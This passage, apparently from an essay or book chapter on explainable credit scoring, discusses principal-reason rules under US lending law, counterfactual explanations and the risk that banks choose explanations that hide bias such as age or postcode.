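In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and its implementing regulation requires lenders to give the *principal* ones. The official commentary on that regulation has long advised lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Lenders must name the factors that actually counted, even if an applicant cannot see how a factor such as the age of her car relates to her creditworthiness. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. As under the European standard, lenders must therefore identify causes in the model, not in the world. But they can list "income" as a reason without stating how much would have been enough.

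The commentary allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose that the first bank's averages are as follows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 41 | −1 |
| Savings | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Debt | −6 | −7 | +1 |
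| Postcode group | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Under this method, her address is the main reason for the refusal, although the closest counterfactual changes only her income. But if everyone who narrowly passed lived in her postcode group, the averages might be 44, 12, −6 and 0, and her income would be the main reason, even with the same formula and the same application. The method compares her with other customers, so whether it reveals a hidden use of postcode can depend on who the bank's other customers are.

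In a 2020 paper, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan discuss principal reasons and counterfactual explanations together, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They argue that the usefulness of such explanations depends on easily overlooked assumptions.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do. Another is that the spread of values in the training data shows how changes in different features compare. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation relies on this assumption, but a 6,000 increase in income may be easy for one customer and impossible for another with the same data. A third assumption is that the features matter only for this decision. A second job might get the applicant her loan but leave her without time to care for her children.

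The other conditions concern the model. It must stay the same until she reapplies, and improving a feature must never hurt her application, though a higher income can do so at the fourth bank. The outcome must also be a simple yes or no, whereas many lenders adjust the interest rate.

Barocas and colleagues also describe a dilemma about autonomy. To choose the most helpful explanation for a customer, a bank would have to know a lot about her life, and collecting that information would intrude on the autonomy the explanation is meant to respect. If the bank chooses without that information, it may steer her towards a change that suits her badly. Either way, the bank has considerable power over what she learns.

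### Recourse or understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the power to choose which counterfactual to give is easy to abuse. A single decision may have thousands of true counterfactuals, so an explainer can search through them for one that suits it. They compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of their data until one gives a publishable result. Companies could hide bias this way, or give different people conflicting explanations.

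In their example, a bank's model rejects a 65-year-old's loan application, mainly because of age. The closest counterfactual is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger. It would also have approved it if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. If the bank gives only explanations that people can act on, it will leave out age, as Baron also warned.

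They add that such explanations shift responsibility to the applicant. Suppose a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls instead. The tenants could do this in their next flat, but the landlord's statement would be an absurd explanation of the fire.

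The case for recourse is strong, however. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people need to know how to reverse harmful decisions in order to plan their lives. The judges in Bayreuth reasoned similarly when they awarded the woman €3,000, partly because people in her position cannot tell which data count against them or how they should behave. An applicant who learns only that the bank counted her age against her has grounds for a complaint, but she may need the loan long before a complaint could succeed.

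Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would keep such advice but call it a "recommendation", and they want every decision to come with an explanation of its core reasons. These reasons may include things nobody can change, such as age, but they point out that knowing which options are closed also helps people plan. They reply to the objection that any true counterfactual gives some understanding by arguing that a remote one gives so little that it is almost trivial.

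Core reasons are hard to identify. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that age weighed most in their example, but they offer no general method for finding such reasons and concede that counterfactual methods may be unsuited to the task. For the loan applicant, income contributes the most points and requires the smallest change, but her address may put her furthest behind the people who narrowly passed. A bank could therefore choose a definition of "core" that keeps the postcode out of its letter.

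One proposed safeguard is for researchers to register their methods and assumptions in advance and keep to them. This would have stopped the lender that Hinns and colleagues describe, which switched rules to avoid mentioning gender, but a lender could still register a rule that it already expects to hide gender. A regulator could prevent this by setting the rule itself, or by requiring lenders to answer applicants who ask whether their gender or address made a difference.
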